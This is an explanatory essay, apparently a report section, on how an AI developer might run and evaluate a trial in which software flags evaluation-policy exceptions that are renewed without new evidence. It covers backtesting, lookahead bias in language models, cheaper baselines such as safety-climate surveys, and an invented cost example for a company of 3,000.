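The developer first chooses one question. "Is our safety practice eroding?" is too broad, because nobody could say afterwards whether a flag was right. "Do teams renew exceptions to the evaluation policy without new evidence?" is much easier to judge, since each exception has a date, an owner and a written request. Looking for unanswered concerns would cover more of what went wrong before the accidents, but reviewers would have to read chat, and some concerns that look unanswered there may have been answered aloud. However, starting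 with exceptions would miss teams that skip a test without asking, since those cases never appear on the register.

The next step is to choose which documents to read. Reading only the register is quickest and least intrusive, but many entries will contain little more than "see thread". Reading all staff chat would catch informal exceptions, but also bring in far more harmless text. A sensible compromise is to read each request, the previous request, and any reports and threads they link to.

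The company then has to choose who holds the data. The safety team knows the jargon and could start at once, but it would be judging its colleagues and perhaps its own exceptions. An outside evaluator is more independent but needs permission to read the files and describe what is in them. For a first trial, the company's internal auditors could hold the data while an outsider checks a sample, as long as nobody can use the data to discipline staff or look for leakers.

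The fourth choice is how to word the rules. In the invented thread, the release manager postponed the full test again because the next model needed the servers. That renewal passes if the rule requires only a new reason, but fails if it requires evidence about the risk of waiting that is newer than the last approval. The second wording is closer to what the sign is meant to catch. The same document should set the thresholds for raising a flag and for continuing or stopping the trial. The developer should date it and give a copy to someone outside the trial, such as the board's safety committee. If anyone changes the rules later, the results so far count only as practice.

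Readers then apply the rules without knowing what happened afterwards. In a live trial nobody knows the outcome yet, but reviewers should also judge each renewal without seeing whether the software flagged it.

Finally, each flag goes to a named person, who must answer in writing within ten working days and say what somebody checked. The team's manager knows the most about an exception but may have approved it, so a senior person with no release to ship is a better choice. If no answer arrives in time, the flag goes to the board committee.

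### Testing on the past

A developer can try the rules on old documents before starting the live trial. Someone who won't be scoring prepares packets, each containing 12 weeks of one team's exception paperwork. Some packets come from the weeks before a known incident and end before anyone recognized the problem, since later documents would reveal the outcome.

The preparer matches each of these with three quiet packets from the same team or a similar one. The quiet packets should have about the same amount of text and come from the same stage of a release, because people write about deadlines before every release. No known incident should have followed any of them within six months.

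The preparer also removes names and replaces dates with day numbers, so that readers can still see how long each exception lasted. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) took a similar precaution when rating the quality of 29 safety questionnaires. They removed the authors' names, years and publication details, and four raters scored the questions separately before meeting to settle their differences.

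Staff readers would recognize many of the incidents, while outside readers would misread the jargon. Outside readers with a glossary are probably the better choice, as long as staff write the glossary before anyone assembles the packets. Each reader should say afterwards which episodes, if any, seemed familiar, so that the developer can also calculate the results without those packets.

Readers and software then try to identify which packet in each set of four came before an incident. With six incidents, someone guessing would get three or more right about 17 percent of the time and four or more about 4 percent, so four is a reasonable pass mark. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how many false alarms to expect, because a quarter of the packets in the trial precede an incident and almost no ordinary paperwork does.

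Some quiet packets may come from teams whose safety practices had worsened but who were lucky, as NASA was on most of the flights that lost foam. After scoring, a separate panel should check test logs and approval dates for all 24 packets without reading the messages. If a reader chose a quiet packet and the logs show the team had been skipping tests, the developer should count that choice separately from ordinary false alarms.

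### Keeping out a model that knows the ending

A language model trained in late 2026 probably has news of the July attack on Hugging Face in its training data. If it flagged OpenAI's messages from June, nobody could tell whether the flag was based on the messages themselves or on that news. Finance researchers have studied this problem closely, because they test models on old company news.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99 percent to "up". For dates after its training data ended, it assigned nearly all the probability to "unknown". A developer could likewise give a model only the company, team and dates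 of each packet, and ask whether a serious incident followed.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2 percent in particular quarters. Models whose training ended too early to know most of the answers still scored as high as 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they had learned which eras tended to have strong growth. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the outcomes, and the fair comparison is with a model that cannot know them. A low score doesn't prove ignorance either, because a model that fails to recall something when asked one way may recall it when asked another (*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, 2026).

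The developer has several ways to limit the problem:

- It can test only periods after the model's release, which *Fake Date Tests* (2026) calls the simplest solution. But there may be very few incidents to test on.
- It can use an older model whose training ended before the incidents. Outsiders have to trust the stated cutoff date, but an AI developer can search its own training data. When Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, they found that its central-bank documents stopped a year before the official cutoff.
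- It can use a model that researchers trained only on text from before a set date. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), none of these models correctly predicted a later president or major event. The largest one in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters, which may be too few for following a long argument about a waiver.
- It can mask names and numbers, but this also removes useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades better from original transcripts than from masked ones, even when the events came after the models' training. Masking every number in a waiver file could hide the fact that this was the third renewal.
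- It can tell the model to ignore what it knows. This is the weakest option, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study in which it left a 52 percent gap to true ignorance.

One of the developer's own older models is probably the best choice, using documents with names masked and numbers left in. The developer should also check whether that model was trained on any internal documents.

### The cheaper sources it has to beat

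Staff surveys are the most studied alternative. Many measure safety climate, employees' shared view of how much priority safety gets at work. Beus and colleagues combined 11 results in which a group's survey came before its injuries, and found a correlation of −0.24 between climate and injuries. Groups with a better climate tended to have fewer later injuries, but climate accounted for only about 6 percent of the differences in injuries between groups. The results varied so much that the true correlation in a particular setting could plausibly lie between −0.65 and 0.18. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which they cite, found a correlation of −0.33 but mixed groups with individuals. The mixing matters because *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found that a group's shared view was more closely tied to injuries than individuals' views.

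Past injuries predicted survey scores (−0.29) slightly better than the scores predicted later injuries. A poor score may therefore partly reflect accidents that managers already know about.

Surveys also go out of date. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) matched 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites of a chemical company to more than 14,000 incident records. For fairly serious incidents, such as broken bones, safety climate accounted for about 11 percent of the differences between sites in the first month, 5 percent over three months, and roughly 1 percent over most longer periods. The exact percentages are uncertain because 42 sites is a small sample. Safety climate did not predict near misses, and the worst incidents were too rare to study. Bergman and colleagues recommend surveying at least every quarter.

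Most of this research measures safety by counting injuries, and low injury counts falsely reassured managers at Texas City. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) instead counted leaks, which are closer to the kind of failure an AI developer would worry about. On 28 offshore oil and gas installations, worse safety climate scores were associated with more leaks over the following 12 months.

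An AI developer's survey can go wrong in simpler ways. In February 2026 Anthropic based a judgment about the risk of AI automating research mainly on a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". Some of these faults could also occur in a survey about safety practice.

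Interviews can help explain a survey score. After the Columbia accident, consultants surveyed all of NASA and got a 45.2 percent response, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. NASA compared well with other organizations on most measures, but one of its two lowest scores was for passing safety concerns upward. The consultants then interviewed more than 120 people, who described obstacles to speaking up. By August 2004 the consultants saw improvement at NASA's four main centers, including Houston. But that December the astronaut John Young said he had asked about 100 people in the astronaut office whether NASA had changed its culture, and nobody raised a hand, according to ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* (2004). This is a good reason to talk to staff as well as survey them, though it doesn't refute the consultants, because people may not answer freely in front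 of their colleagues.

Counts from concern-reporting channels are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they write that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years. They argue that reports let managers deal with problems early, though well-run companies may simply encourage more reports. At Bergman's chemical company, by contrast, sites where staff had filed more voluntary "learning event" reports later had worse climate scores. A developer should therefore investigate a sudden fall in reports but not assume that every rise is a good sign.

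A count of overdue safety actions is the hardest baseline for the software to beat because it requires almost no interpretation. For the exceptions trial, a database query could list every exception that a team has renewed three or more times. The software has to find real cases that this query misses, such as a second renewal whose "new analysis" copies the old one. For a fair comparison, each source should produce its list before the reviewers reveal their judgments.

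### A trial at a company of 3,000

All the figures in this example are invented. The developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 240 test models or approve their release. It has records of six past incidents, and in most of them staff discovered after a release that a test had been skipped. It runs the backward-looking test on 24 packets of about 80 documents each, and then a six-month live trial. During the trial, teams renew 180 exceptions with about 12 documents each, so the software reads about 2,160 documents.

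| Work | Amount | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the rules and glossary, preparing packets | 24 packets | 80 |
| Reading the old packets | Two readers, two hours per packet | 96 |
| Judging every renewal | 180, at 30 minutes each | 90 |
| Second readings, to measure agreement | 60, at 30 minutes each | 30 |
| Answering flags | 45, at 20 minutes each | 15 |
| Total | | 311 |

At $100 an hour, the staff time costs about $31,000. The reviewers judge all 180 renewals, including those the software did not flag, and find that 30 had no new evidence behind them. The software flagged 24 of the 30, along with 21 harmless renewals. The database query listed 40 renewals, 16 of them real cases, and staff reported four more real cases through the concern channel. Surveys and interviews identified teams under pressure but no further renewals. Together the cheaper sources found 20 of the 30 cases,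 and the software found seven more.

The developer compares these results with the limits it wrote down beforehand.

| Measure | Continue | Stop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident packets picked correctly by the software | 4 or more of 6 | 2 or fewer | 4 |
| Flags that are real cases | At least a third | Under a fifth | 24 of 45 |
| Real cases that no cheaper source found | 5 or more | 1 or none | 7 |
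| Flags answered within ten working days | At least 90% | Under 75% | 42 of 45 |
| Real flagged cases where the team ran the test or produced new evidence | At least half | Under a quarter | 15 of 24 |

The trial should continue only if it meets every condition in the second column, and any result in the third column should end it. Anything in between justifies one more six-month period, with new documents. These results narrowly justify continuing. With only 45 flags, the true share of real cases could reasonably be from 39 to 67 percent. That whole range is above the one-third limit, but with a limit of one half, the decision would have depended largely on chance.

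A company this size could also manage without the software. Judging all 180 renewals takes 90 hours every six months and finds all 30 cases. Checking and answering only the flags would take about 38 hours but miss six cases. The software would be more useful if the developer extended it to chat, where nobody could read everything. Real cases are much rarer in chat, so the developer could expect far fewer than half of the flags to be right and would need a new trial.

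Six months is too short to show whether the system prevents serious incidents, since there might be none in that time even without it. The limits therefore apply to how many lapses people find and correct.

### Signs that a trial is failing

Some failures would not appear in the software's accuracy figures, so the developer needs to watch other records during the trial.

| Failure | How it shows |
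| --- | --- |
| Nobody acts on the flags | Answers come late, or say only "noted" |
| Teams learn to satisfy the measure | Fewer renewals lack evidence, but test logs show as many late tests and incidents as before |
| People stop writing things down | Messages in safety channels fall while the number of releases stays the same |
| Teams stop asking for exceptions | The register shrinks, but required tests are still missing from the logs |
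| The software or the rules drift | Flags jump in the week of a model upgrade, or reviewers agree less often |

Message volume can fall for innocent reasons, so the developer should record normal volumes in safety channels and unrelated ones for several months before announcing the trial. If volume then falls only in the safety channels, someone staff trust should ask them why, and the developer should pause the trial until it has an answer.

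If the named person ignores a quarter of the flags, better software won't help. The developer should end the trial or give the job of answering them to someone with the authority to delay a release. The trial should also stop at once if anyone uses its data to discipline an employee or search for a leaker, even if the flags have been accurate.
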